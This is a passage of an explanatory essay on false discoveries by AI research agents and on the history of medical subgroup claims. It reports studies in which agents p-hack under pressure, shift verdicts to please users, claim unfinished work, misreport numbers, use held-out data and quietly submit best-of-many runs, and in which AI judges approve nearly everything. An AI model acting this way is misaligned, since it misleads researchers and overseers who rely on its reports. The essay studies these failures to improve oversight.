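An outright request for support had a much larger effect on one agent. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked for the results that best matched the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 without the request. Codex hardly changed, going from 3 supportive runs to 5. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, so the request mainly changed how the agent got from its estimates to a verdict. Half of its conclusions cited a decision rule from its own plan when there was no such request, such as requiring four of six outcomes to be significant, but only 2 of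 20 did when there was. The rule for turning a table of estimates into a yes or no is therefore another analytic choice that can change the conclusion, and checking the estimates won't reveal it.

### When AI analysts agree

Some studies find that AI analysts vary less than people do. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 test the same six hypotheses about trading in European stock-index futures that 164 human teams had already tested. For five of the six, the middle 80% of estimates from 158 AI runs covered a narrower range than the middle 80% of human estimates.

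One reason may be that these agents never saw the data. The data were confidential, so the model wrote its code from a description, and a program ran the code locally. The model revised code that crashed or left results missing, but it didn't explore the data and then change the analysis, which removes much of the opportunity for forking paths.

The agents also made similar choices. They rarely dropped the opening and closing periods of the trading day or treated outliers, though a fair number of the human teams did. On the more complex hypotheses, their typical estimate differed from the human one. After Huang and colleagues matched every analysis to the nearest path in a common set of choices and recalculated the results, the median estimate of the yearly change in market efficiency was +3.5% for the AI runs and −4.8% for the human teams. The researchers don't say which is right, and they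 use the word "errors" only for departures from human practice. But at least one of the medians must be far from the correct value, and the AI runs' agreement with one another doesn't show that the human median is the wrong one.

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) let 150 Claude Code agents explore ten years of trading data from a large American stock fund for themselves, and asked whether daily trading volume had changed. The 90 agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of about 6% a year, while the 60 that counted shares typically found a decline of about 5% a year. Both answers can be correct because the fund's price had roughly doubled. Estimates within each group agreed closely, with the middle half lying within 0.25 percentage points of each other.

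How much agents disagree therefore depends heavily on how precise the question is. The instructions defined the quoted bid-ask spread, a measure of trading costs, and all 150 agents found that it had fallen. Similarly, when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the specification that one human team had documented in the red-card study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result.

Running the same agent many times can't reveal an error that all the runs share. Write b for the shared error and s for the standard deviation of each run's own independent error. The average of n runs then has an expected squared error of

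b² + s²/n.

More runs shrink the second term but not the first. If an overseer wanted to know about dollar volume but had only the 60 runs that counted shares, the estimates would agree almost perfectly and still be wrong by more than 10 percentage points.

Agents shared habits of this kind in several places. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a straight-line trend over time, whereas 58% of the human teams in the futures study had used changes from one period to the next. To measure market efficiency, every agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 chose the variance ratio, while 87% of those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose autocorrelation. A user with access to only one of these models could easily mistake its habit for a consensus. On the immigration question, Alizadeh and colleagues found 32 analytic choices that human teams had made but neither Claude Code nor Codex ever did. One was to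 use data from six Eastern European countries, so agreement between those agents could not show whether the result holds in Poland or Hungary.

Agents can also come to agree by copying. Gao and Xiao showed their agents the five reports that AI reviewers had rated highest and let them revise their work. Four of the five reports used the same measure of how much trades move prices. Of the 60 agents that had used a different measure, 58 switched to it, and the spread of estimates fell by 80%. The five reports did not all measure trading volume the same way, but 91% of the agents still changed their measure, many from dollars to shares and others from shares to dollars.

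## How often do AI agents report effects that are not there?

We can measure how often agents report false effects by giving them null data, where any effect they report must be a false positive. Agreement between agents doesn't tell us this. Liu (2026) tested agents on null data in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, using a standard finance problem, predicting next month's return on an investment.

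### Searching data with no signal

Each agent received 700 months of simulated returns and eight other series that might predict them. It could make up to 40 calls to run code and test specifications. It then had to say whether its model would beat a simple benchmark, the average of all past returns. The instructions allowed it to answer that no model would, but set no standard of evidence for a "yes".

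Liu generated the returns from the equation

r(t+1) = μ + βx(t) + ε(t+1),

in which μ sets the average return, x(t) is the value of one of the eight series in month t, ε is random noise and β is the strength of the link. In 110 of the 350 datasets β was zero and there was nothing to find. In the others, one series had a weak link that explained between 0.25% and 1% of the variation in returns.

On the null data, Claude Opus 5.5 claimed success in 34% of datasets, GPT-6.1 Sol in 16%, GPT-6.1 Terra in 44%, and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B in 35%. For comparison, Liu ran a conventional regression test on each series and on the past year's average return, correcting for nine tests, and found a link in 8% of the same datasets.

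Multiple testing could explain rates like these. With eight independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 34%. In 80 of Liu's null datasets, the best of the eight series was significant before correction 51% of the time, and the agents claimed success in 16% to 42% of the 80. So they were stricter than someone who takes the smallest p-value at face value, but most were far more lenient than someone who corrects for the search. The instructions had not set an error rate, so this leniency did not violate them.

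The agents also stated how likely their model was to beat the benchmark. When Opus claimed success, its average stated probability was 59%, but its model beat the benchmark over the next 360 months in only 41% of cases. For Terra, the figures were 66% and 35%. The stated probabilities barely helped predict which claims would hold up.

### Are the agents better at finding real effects?

An agent with many false positives might still be useful if it found real effects that a conventional test misses. When a series explained 1% of the variation, Opus claimed success in 74% of datasets and Terra in 84%, while the regression test found a link in 56%. Any test detects more links if the standard of evidence is lowered, so these rates alone don't show that the agents were better at finding real effects. Liu therefore loosened the regression test until its false positive rate equalled each agent's,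 and then compared how often the agent and the test detected a real link.

| Agent | Claims success when there is a real link | Difference from loosened test, fresh simulations | Difference from loosened test, same datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74% | −10 points | +6 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57% | −10 points | −1 point |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 84% | −3 points | +11 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 44% | −42 points | −26 points |

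The last two columns differ because the agents' own null datasets happened to contain unusually many misleading series. For the three commercial agents, every confidence interval includes zero, so there is no clear sign that they detect more than an equally lenient test. But the intervals are wide, and Terra's last figure could plausibly be anything from −2 to +24. Qwen3-32B was clearly worse than the test, and it claimed success about as often when there was no effect as when there was one.

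The likelihood ratio from the discussion of phantom evidence makes these numbers comparable. Opus and Terra were each about twice as likely to claim success when there was a real link as when there was none. The ratio was 3.5 for Sol and about seven for the regression test at its usual threshold. A "yes" from Opus or Terra is therefore only weak evidence of a real link.

Liu's design favours the regression test because the only real pattern was a linear relationship with one series, which is what the test is designed to detect. Agents might do better where the true pattern is more complicated.

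### What one added sentence changed

Liu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agents to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, "taking into account every specification you evaluated". Liu also reran Sol and Terra without the sentence, in case the models had changed since the first runs, so their starting figures differ slightly from those above.

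| Agent | False positives without the sentence | False positives with it | Detection without the sentence | Detection with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

Across the three agents, 100 verdicts on null data changed from success to no success, and none changed the other way. This is a large improvement from one sentence, but the agents also lost much of their ability to find real effects.

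Some of that loss is unavoidable, because any stricter standard misses more real links. A regression test with Opus's new false positive rate would detect about 39% of them, so Opus, which detected 45%, lost no more than it had to. Sol and Terra behaved as if the standard were much stricter than the 5% the sentence specified. Even a test with a 1% false positive rate would detect about 25% of the links, but Sol detected 6% and Terra 15%. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the agents' earlier error rates, because Opus's and Terra's were similar.

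Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common real effects are. Suppose one in ten of the questions given to an agent has a real link of this strength. Without the sentence, about 19% of Opus's positive reports and 16% of Terra's would be true. With it, a little over 60% would be true for both, although false positive rates this low are based on a handful of cases. Sol's result is harder to judge. With the sentence, it had no false positives in 110 datasets, but its actual false positive rate could be as high as 3%. At that rate, only about 18% of its few positive reports would be true, compared with 25% without the sentence.

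An instruction is also a weak control because the agent still decides how to carry it out. Liu's instruction gave a threshold but did not specify a test, so each agent chose its own way of accounting for its search. Other instructions can have the opposite effect. In another experiment with 160 datasets, some with a real link and some without, Liu told the agents either that earlier research pointed to a genuine signal or that prediction was very unlikely to work.

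| Agent | Claims success after the sceptical sentence | No added sentence | After the optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The optimistic sentence also raised the number of claims on null data. Some of Terra's models had exploited repeated stretches in this batch of simulated data, but a 42-point gap between optimism and scepticism remained even when Liu counted those runs in the way least favourable to the finding. A user who mentions that "previous studies suggest" an effect could therefore accidentally undo some of the protection. Liu did not test the two kinds of sentence together.

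The alternative is to let a fixed test decide instead of the agent. When Liu applied such a test to the agents' forecasts for the 360 months they had not seen, no more than 5% of the null datasets gave a positive result. The test produced fewer false positives than the agents' own unguided verdicts, but it detected only 25% to 28% of the real links.

These error rates are for four agents on one kind of task. An overseer can measure the rate for another task by shuffling the data and running the agent again. But neither test gives the share of an agent's real-world findings that are false, because that also depends on what share of the hypotheses it tests are true, which is unknown.

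### Asking for significance

Liu's agents had no particular reason to favor a positive answer, but real users often want one. *Intelligence Without Integrity* distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the right answer from the pressures that lead a capable analyst to a different one.

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents under pressure would p-hack, meaning try analyses until one is significant. They ran 640 sessions with data from four published papers that had reported null results, using eight prompts that varied the framing of the task and the pressure for a significant finding. The agents refused when a prompt openly asked for p-hacking. But when a prompt asked for the upper bound of the plausible estimates and presented the search as a responsible way to report uncertainty, both agents searched through many specifications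 and returned the most extreme result, which in some cases tripled the estimated effect.

A published null result doesn't establish the absence of an effect as firmly as simulated null data does, because the true effect might not be exactly zero. But the data were the same under every prompt, so the larger estimates came from the wording of the prompt.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which the prompt told agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to those in the original paper. On tasks where the published result could not be reproduced, accuracy fell to 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. But overall accuracy stayed near 94% for Claude Code and rose from 62% to 74% for Codex, presumably because most of the published results were reproducible and the prompt pointed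 the agents towards the right answer. An overseer who checked only the overall score would have concluded that the prompt was harmless or even helpful.

Models also differ in how readily they refuse. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of 13 language models in which every major model would help with academic fraud or junk science in some form. Versions of Claude resisted repeated requests best, and versions of Grok and early versions of GPT did worst. An Anthropic researcher, acting in a personal capacity, devised the test with the physicist Paul Ginsparg.

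Refusals probably protect best against users who say openly that they want to cheat. A user who sincerely believes that asking for the upper bound is good practice would get the same inflated estimate as one who asks for it to hide an intent to cheat.

### Errors in papers written by agents

The tests so far score a single verdict or estimate. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, examined whole papers. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, and an AI judge compared each of the 135 resulting papers with its code and logs. None met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check.

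| Defect (a paper can have several) | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported results for the baseline method | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

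The most clearly statistical defect is the use of held-out data, which makes a method look better on new data than it really is. Misleading comparisons and misreported baselines can also make a method look like an improvement when it is no better than the method it is compared with. But the three most common defects are mainly failures to report the work accurately, so the failure rate of 84% (114 of 135 papers) is not a false positive rate. Some of the failed papers may have correct conclusions, and some of the 21 that passed may have wrong ones.

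The failures also varied widely by agent. GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. GPT-6-Astra was also the judge. In a sample of 52 papers, it gave 86.5% the same integrity verdict on all four readings, but it could still be consistently too harsh or too lenient. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from another company regrade 30 of the papers in *Beyond fabrication*, and it passed twice as many as GPT-6-Astra had. Both judges ranked the companies' agents in the same order, so the comparison between agents is probably more reliable than the total of 114 failures.

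Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numerical claims in 18 of the papers by hand to find where the wrong numbers came from. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Searching the files for a reported number would therefore miss most of these errors, and in their data it accepted between 87% and 95% of them.

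A number that an agent reports can be real but misleading if the agent picked it as the best of many runs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study called InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. After the evaluator removed the selection that the task didn't permit, little of the claimed improvement remained. The transcripts showed that the agents knew what they were doing.

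Coding errors can also create false effects. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) tested Claude on records of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. Two of the 17 written summaries contained clinically meaningful errors. One run wrongly reported that eyes with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time, when the reverse was true. The agent called the result paradoxical instead of checking its code. Some errors recurred across runs. In two of the three modes tested, all six runs in which the agent planned its own analysis left out the same 184 eyes because of the same mistake in a cut-off.

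### Do models avoid negative answers?

If agents tend to avoid reporting that an effect is absent, false positives would be one result. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, looked for this tendency in the hypotheses that language models propose. They gave 26 models research puzzles from preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked them to suggest hypotheses. The preprints' authors had predicted the absence of an effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had predicted an absence, none of the models did.

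A text classifier produced that result. The ratings from several thousand scientists bear on a second question, whether models reject weak ideas. The scientists rated weak hypotheses harshly, while models acting as judges placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. The models' ratings never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality. The models also preferred AI-generated ideas. DeepSeek R1, for example, gave AI-generated hypotheses an average novelty rating of 7.30 out of 9, compared with 6.20 for the authors' own.

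This evidence concerns the ideas models propose, not the results they report. A model that seldom predicts a null effect might still report one faithfully when the data show it, and Liu's agents did decline to claim success in most of the null datasets. Human authors hardly ever predict null effects either, so their rate is within one percentage point of the models' rate. The finding about judges seems more worrying for oversight. Several systems in this field use one model to screen another's output, and a screen that approves nearly everything won't remove many false discoveries.

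Bao and colleagues also found that, across 39 million papers, the share containing no null statement rose after ChatGPT's release. AI may have contributed to the rise, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

### Mass-produced papers from a health survey

Published research gives some idea of what happens when searching becomes easy. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, or NHANES, records the health, diet and laboratory results of thousands of Americans in each two-year round. The data are public, and free software packages can download and analyse them automatically. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers that linked a single factor in these data to a single health condition. An average of four such papers a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, followed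 by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers. Each reported a significant link, to factors ranging from vitamin C to blood cadmium, and none corrected its significance tests for the other factors that someone might have tested. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 links as one set of tests and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the findings declared. Only 13 links remained significant. The other 15 had uncorrected p-values between 0.008 and 0.044.

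Some of the 15 rejected links may be real, because the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction is strict. The better-known Benjamini–Hochberg correction, at the same 5% level, would have kept all 28, because every p-value was already below 0.05. Some of the 13 surviving links may also be false, because the list contains only published links. A recent round of the survey had more than 700 variables, and nobody knows how many of them researchers had tested against depression before finding these 28. A correction that included the missing tests could leave fewer than 13. Confounding could also explain links that survive any correction, as it could in the study of older British women.

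Researchers could also choose which years of data to analyse. Of 14 papers about one marker of inflammation, ten used only part of the available data. Two of them linked the marker to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020. The survey had diabetes data from 1999 to 2020. Suchak and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had chosen the years after seeing the results.

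It is also uncertain how much of the increase AI caused. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools helped with the analysis and perhaps the writing, and that some of the papers came from paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fabricated manuscripts. They base this on how suddenly the number of papers grew and how similar the papers are. They did not show that any particular paper used AI, and they explicitly decline to attribute individual papers to paper mills. Ordinary scripts could have produced much of this work, since some of the software packages are older than current language models.

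*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* adds to the suspicion. It found that the number of NHANES papers studying the same factor and condition as another paper rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Three pairs of factor and condition had six papers each. This evidence also relies on timing, so it can't separate the effect of language models from that of paper mills or easier access to the data.

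## What became of subgroup claims in medicine?

Most AI-assisted findings are too new to have been retested. Subgroup claims in medicine are much older, and later trials have tested some of the best-known ones.

### Aspirin and the signs of the zodiac

The ISIS-2 trial tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported that 804 of the 8,587 patients assigned aspirin died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 assigned a placebo. Aspirin cut the odds of vascular death by 23%, with a p-value below 0.00001.

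The investigators also divided the patients by star sign, to warn readers about subgroup analyses. Aspirin seemed to raise the odds of death by 9% among patients born under Gemini or Libra and to lower them by 28% among everyone else.

An interaction test would not have exposed this as nonsense, because the published figures give a p-value of about 0.002 for the difference between the two groups of star signs. But nobody had a reason to group Gemini and Libra together before seeing the deaths. There are 2,047 ways to split twelve signs into two groups, and on average about four of them would reach p = 0.002 by chance.

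An earlier trial, ISIS-1, had tested the beta-blocker atenolol. *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, a table from the Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group, gives the trial's results by star sign. Over the first two days, atenolol cut deaths by 71% in patients born under Leo and by an average of 24% in the other eleven signs. Over the first week, only patients born under Scorpio had a significant benefit.

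ISIS-2 also found differences as large as those between star signs in subgroups that a doctor might take more seriously. Aspirin had no apparent effect in people with diabetes or in people who had already had a heart attack. The investigators believed neither result. Results from another trial had suggested the opposite pattern for diabetes. Among the ISIS-2 patients with a previous heart attack, aspirin clearly reduced the number who had another one (38 of 1,454, compared with 66 of 1,483 on placebo).

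### Aspirin for men only

The belief that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women came largely from *A randomized trial of aspirin and sulfinpyrazone in threatened stroke* (1978), a Canadian trial of 585 patients with warning signs of a stroke. Aspirin cut the risk of stroke or death by 31% overall and by 48% in men, but the trial found no significant trend in women. The investigators concluded that aspirin worked "for men with threatened stroke". The whole trial recorded only 85 strokes and 42 deaths across four treatment groups.

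In 1988, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed professional labelling that recommended aspirin after a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke, in men only. One commenter objected that in the ISIS-2 trial, aspirin after a heart attack had reduced deaths almost equally in both sexes, by 2.4 percentage points in men and 2.6 in women. The FDA agreed and changed "men" to "patients" in *Internal Analgesic, Antipyretic, and Antirheumatic Drug Products for Over-The-Counter Human Use* (1998), explaining that the early trials had included very few women and that later trials had not confirmed a difference between the sexes.

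The later evidence was not perfect. One of the trials the FDA cited had combined aspirin with a second drug, and a Swedish trial found no effect in either sex. But it took much less evidence to put the original claim into the proposed label than to remove it, twenty years after the Canadian trial. I don't know of a good estimate of how many strokes the claim led to, and doctors could prescribe aspirin to women in the meantime.

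More recently the claim has reversed, and aspirin is said to prevent first strokes only in women. According to *Aspirin for Primary Stroke Prevention*, the Women's Health Study gave aspirin or a placebo to 39,876 initially healthy women and found 17% fewer strokes with aspirin. *Sex and hypertensive organ damage* describes a pooled analysis of 11 aspirin trials in initially healthy people, in which aspirin lowered the odds of an ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked artery, by 24% in women and by a non-significant 6% in men. The review calls this difference "evident", but an interaction test on its figures gives p = 0.29, so the analysis is poor evidence that the effect is limited to women.

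A large trial in healthy older people, *Low-Dose Aspirin and the Risk of Stroke and Intracerebral Bleeding*, found no sign that aspirin's effect on ischaemic stroke depended on sex. People aged 85 and over had about half as many of these strokes with aspirin as without it, and the confidence interval excluded zero effect. A similar result might well have become a recommendation in 1978, but the investigators discounted this one because it rested on 38 strokes and the interaction test gave p = 0.15.

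### Amlodipine in heart failure

The amlodipine case is more troubling because the investigators did most things right. The PRAISE trial tested amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, in 1,153 patients with severe heart failure. The main outcome, death or hospital admission for a major cardiovascular event, did not differ significantly between the drug and placebo groups (p = 0.31). But among patients whose heart failure did not come from blocked coronary arteries, amlodipine cut the risk of death by 46% (confidence interval 21% to 63%, p < 0.001). NEJM Clinician (1996) reports that 63% of patients had coronary disease, which leaves about 425 in this subgroup.

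The investigators had defined the subgroup beforehand and randomised its patients separately, and the difference between the two patient groups was significant. Freemantle (2001), in *Interpreting the results of secondary end points and subgroup analyses*, quotes their judgement that the benefit probably "reflects a true effect of amlodipine".

The investigators then tested the subgroup finding in a second trial, PRAISE-2. *Effect of amlodipine on the survival of patients* (2013) reports that they randomised 1,654 patients whose heart failure was not caused by coronary disease and followed them for a median of 33 months. There were 278 deaths with amlodipine and 262 with the placebo. When they combined these patients with the matching subgroup from the first trial, the risk of death was 3% lower with amlodipine, with a confidence interval from 17% lower to 13% higher.

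Milton Packer, who presented the results in 2000, said the original benefit was most likely due to chance, according to *CHF drug trials are highlight of ACC 2000*. If so, it was unusual, because chance should rarely produce a p-value below 0.001 in a trial with two planned subgroups. But many trials plan subgroups, and striking results are the ones that attract a follow-up trial.

A less careful example comes from a panel discussion, Roes and Wittes (2023), in *14th Annual University of Pennsylvania Conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*. In an early trial of oregovomab, an antibody for ovarian cancer, 79% of high-risk patients on the drug were alive and disease-free after six months, compared with 39% on placebo (p = 0.04). Wittes pointed out that the published paper left out the other half of the participants, who had done worse on the drug, and that the trial as a whole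 showed no effect. Anyone who believed the drug helped high-risk patients should also have believed it harmed low-risk patients. The developers ran a phase 3 trial in high-risk patients anyway, and it showed no difference.

### How often the claims held up

Surveys of ordinary trials are a better guide than famous failures, which may not be typical. *Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials* (Sun, Briel and colleagues, 2012) examined 469 trials from 2007. Of these, 207 reported subgroup analyses, and 64 claimed a subgroup effect on the trial's main outcome. The reviewers checked each claim against ten credibility criteria, such as whether the investigators had named the subgroup in advance, and 54 of the 64 (84%) met four or fewer.

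Six claims (9%) had a significant interaction test. Investigators had correctly predicted the direction of the difference for four claims. Confident wording only slightly indicated better evidence, since just three of the 20 strongest claims met more than five criteria. Claims in the five most cited journals did no better than the rest.

Some of these claims may have been better than they looked, because a reviewer can't give credit for work that a paper omits. Half of the 64 trials reported doing an interaction test, but only 20 gave its p-value or enough data to calculate one. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that there was little empirical proof that their criteria separate true claims from false ones. Still, investigators often claimed a difference without testing for it. Their protocol, *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)* (2009), cites a survey of surgical trials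 in which investigators looked at 54 possible subgroup effects, claimed 39 of them and reported an interaction test for three.

Among trials without a significant main result, Sun and colleagues found, those with industry funding were more likely than others to report subgroup analyses.

In *Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims*, Wallach, Sullivan and Trepanowski (2017) collected 117 subgroup claims from the abstracts of trial reports and found that 46 had a significant interaction test. Most of those 46 lacked prespecification and a correction for multiple testing. Other researchers had tried to corroborate only five of the 46, and none of the attempts produced a significant interaction.

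Five retested claims are too few to conclude that all 46 were false. The other 41, which nobody had retested, probably matter more. Doctors could not tell which of them were true, and the claims stayed in the literature.

### Why subgroup analyses are weak

A trial that is large enough to show whether a treatment works is usually far too small to show whether it works better in some patients than in others. Suppose a trial assigns half of its N patients to the treatment, and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ. The overall effect is the difference between two averages, each based on N/2 patients, so its variance is

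σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N.

Now split the patients equally into men and women. The effect in men compares two averages of N/4 patients each, which gives a variance of 8σ²/N, and the same goes for women. The two estimates are independent, so the variance of the difference between them is

8σ²/N + 8σ²/N = 16σ²/N.

This is four times the variance of the overall effect, so the standard error is twice as large. To detect with the same power a difference between men and women as big as the overall effect, the trial needs four times as many patients. If the difference is half as big, the trial needs sixteen times as many.

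The table applies this to a treatment that adds 7 points on average, in a trial with 80% power to detect that overall effect.

| Effect in one half | Effect in the other half | Difference | Power of the interaction test | Sample needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 14 | 80% | the same |
| 10.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 29% | 4 times as large |
| 8.75 | 5.25 | 3.5 | 11% | 16 times as large |
| 7.7 | 6.3 | 1.4 | 6% | 100 times as large |

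Brookes and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, got the same 29% and fourfold increase from simulations. They also simulated the mistake of comparing p-values between subgroups that don't truly differ. Depending on the design, 7% to 64% of simulated trials showed a significant treatment effect in only one subgroup.

Differences between subgroups are harder to estimate when the subgroups are unequal in size. If one subgroup contains a tenth of the patients, the variance of the estimated difference is about 11 times that of the overall effect, compared with four times for equal subgroups. The early aspirin trials had this problem because they included few women.

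Low power also reduces the share of significant differences that are real. If one in ten tested subgroup differences is real and as large as the overall effect, 1,000 interaction tests with 29% power would give 29 true findings and 45 false ones. The winner's curse would exaggerate the true findings by at least 40%.

Low power weakens the evidence from failed retests as well. Suppose the five effects that researchers tried to corroborate in Wallach's survey were all real, and each attempt had 29% power. There would still be an 18% chance that all five attempts failed. PRAISE-2 is much more convincing because it enrolled only the relevant patients, nearly four times as many as in the original subgroup, and tested the drug's effect in them directly.

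### Subgroup effects that were real

Some differences between subgroups are real, including one in ISIS-2. The investigators had decided in advance that their most important subsidiary analysis would be of the delay before treatment. Streptokinase cut the odds of death by 35% in patients who entered the trial within four hours of the first pain, compared with 16% at five to twelve hours and 21% after that. These figures are too imprecise to show a clear pattern on their own. But across six trials, the reduction was 31% within three hours and 14% after more than six, a significant difference (p < 0.02).

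The drug helped both groups here, but by different amounts. The ISIS-2 investigators thought this was typical in medicine. They expected effects to vary between biological subgroups in size but usually not in direction.

The antibodies cetuximab and panitumumab benefit some subgroups of patients with bowel cancer but not others. They block EGFR, a receptor on the surface of cells that triggers growth. RAS proteins carry the growth signal inside the cell, so if a mutation keeps RAS permanently switched on, blocking the receptor should have no effect.

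*K-ras Mutations and Benefit from Cetuximab in Advanced Colorectal Cancer* (Karapetis et al., 2008) checked this with stored tumour samples from a trial that had compared cetuximab with supportive care alone. Patients without a mutation in the KRAS gene lived for a median of 9.5 months with cetuximab and 4.8 months without it. In patients with a mutation, the drug made practically no difference to survival (hazard ratio 0.98), and the interaction test gave p = 0.01. A trial of panitumumab showed the same pattern. Doctors now test tumours for RAS mutations before they prescribe either drug, which spares many patients a toxic treatment that would not help them.

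This claim survived, unlike the one about amlodipine, for several reasons. The researchers knew from the biology which group should fail to benefit, and smaller studies had already suggested the same thing. All of the benefit was in one group, so the difference was as large as it could be without the drug doing harm. An ordinary trial has a reasonable chance of detecting a difference that large, as the first row of the table shows. A separate trial with a different antibody also found the same result. Prespecification doesn't explain why this claim survived, since the amlodipine subgroup was in the protocol, while the researchers tested the tumours for KRAS only after the trial had enrolled its patients.

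A plausible biological explanation is not enough to establish a subgroup claim. In the panel discussion, the biostatistician Lisa McShane recalled that successes with targeted cancer drugs had led researchers to launch many trials that matched a drug to a mutation. She guessed that about 20% or fewer of the early single-arm trials had succeeded. Roes added that, in his experience, people can find a plausible explanation for any association after the fact, and would probably find one for the opposite association too.

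### The cost of ignoring true differences

The cardiologist Peter Sleight took the sceptical side in a debate in 2000. In *Subgroup analyses in clinical trials: fun to look at - but don't believe them!* (Sleight, 2000), he advised doctors to apply the whole trial's proportional effect to the patient's own level of risk. This allows treatment to differ between patients without any subgroup claim. If a drug cuts deaths by a quarter in everyone, it saves 25 lives per 1,000 among patients with a 10% risk of dying but only 2.5 per 1,000 among those with a 1% risk, so a doctor might reasonably treat only the first group.

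In *A subversive view of subsets*, Julian (2000) replied on behalf of clinicians that doctors should use biologically sensible subgroups even on imperfect evidence, because adequately sized trials seldom test the hypotheses that subgroups suggest. His example was early beta-blockers for heart attacks. A 1986 analysis of 27,536 patients found that the drugs saved six lives per 1,000, so guidelines recommended them for nearly everyone. By 1999 the pooled data covered 29,260 patients and the benefit was no longer significant. Julian thought it ridiculous to treat everybody because of the first analysis and nobody because of the second, when the drugs plausibly helped some patients more than others.

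This argument does little to justify having an AI agent search a dataset for responders. Julian called it "quite wrong" to use a computer to look for significant subgroups, and his argument depends on doctors knowing beforehand which differences to expect.

The neurologist Peter Rothwell made a more careful version of the case in *Subgroup analysis in randomised controlled trials* (2005). He argued that the average result can mislead doctors when patients differ greatly in risk, when the disease has different mechanisms, or when the question is how soon to treat. One example is surgery on a narrowed carotid artery, the main artery in the neck, which prevents strokes but can also cause them. Rothwell and colleagues pooled data from two large trials in 2004. Among patients who had entered the trials within two weeks of their last symptoms, surgeons had to operate on about five to prevent one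 stroke over five years. Among those who had entered after more than twelve weeks, they had to operate on 125. The overall average would have hidden how much the benefit of surgery fell with delay.

Rothwell wanted investigators to define a few important subgroups in advance, give reasons for them, and either make the trial large enough to test them or pool several trials. He was sceptical of unplanned subgroup findings, however small their p-values, and he and Sleight largely agreed about those.

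Doctors can treat patients who cannot benefit or withhold treatment from patients who can, and which mistake is worse depends on the treatment. The ISIS-2 investigators estimated that giving streptokinase to patients who could not benefit might cause one or two unnecessary deaths per 1,000, while withholding streptokinase and aspirin from patients who could benefit might cause about 50. When the harms are this unequal, a doctor should need strong evidence before excluding any subgroup. Treating everyone does much more harm when the treatment is a risky operation or an expensive cancer drug with serious side effects, so a true subgroup effect is worth a great deal of effort to find.

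## How is a subgroup claim judged credible?

Researchers rarely test a subgroup claim in a second trial, so doctors usually have to judge it on the evidence from the first. Methodologists have written checklists for this since the early 1990s, and a reader can also apply them to a subgroup that an AI agent found.

### From seven criteria to five questions

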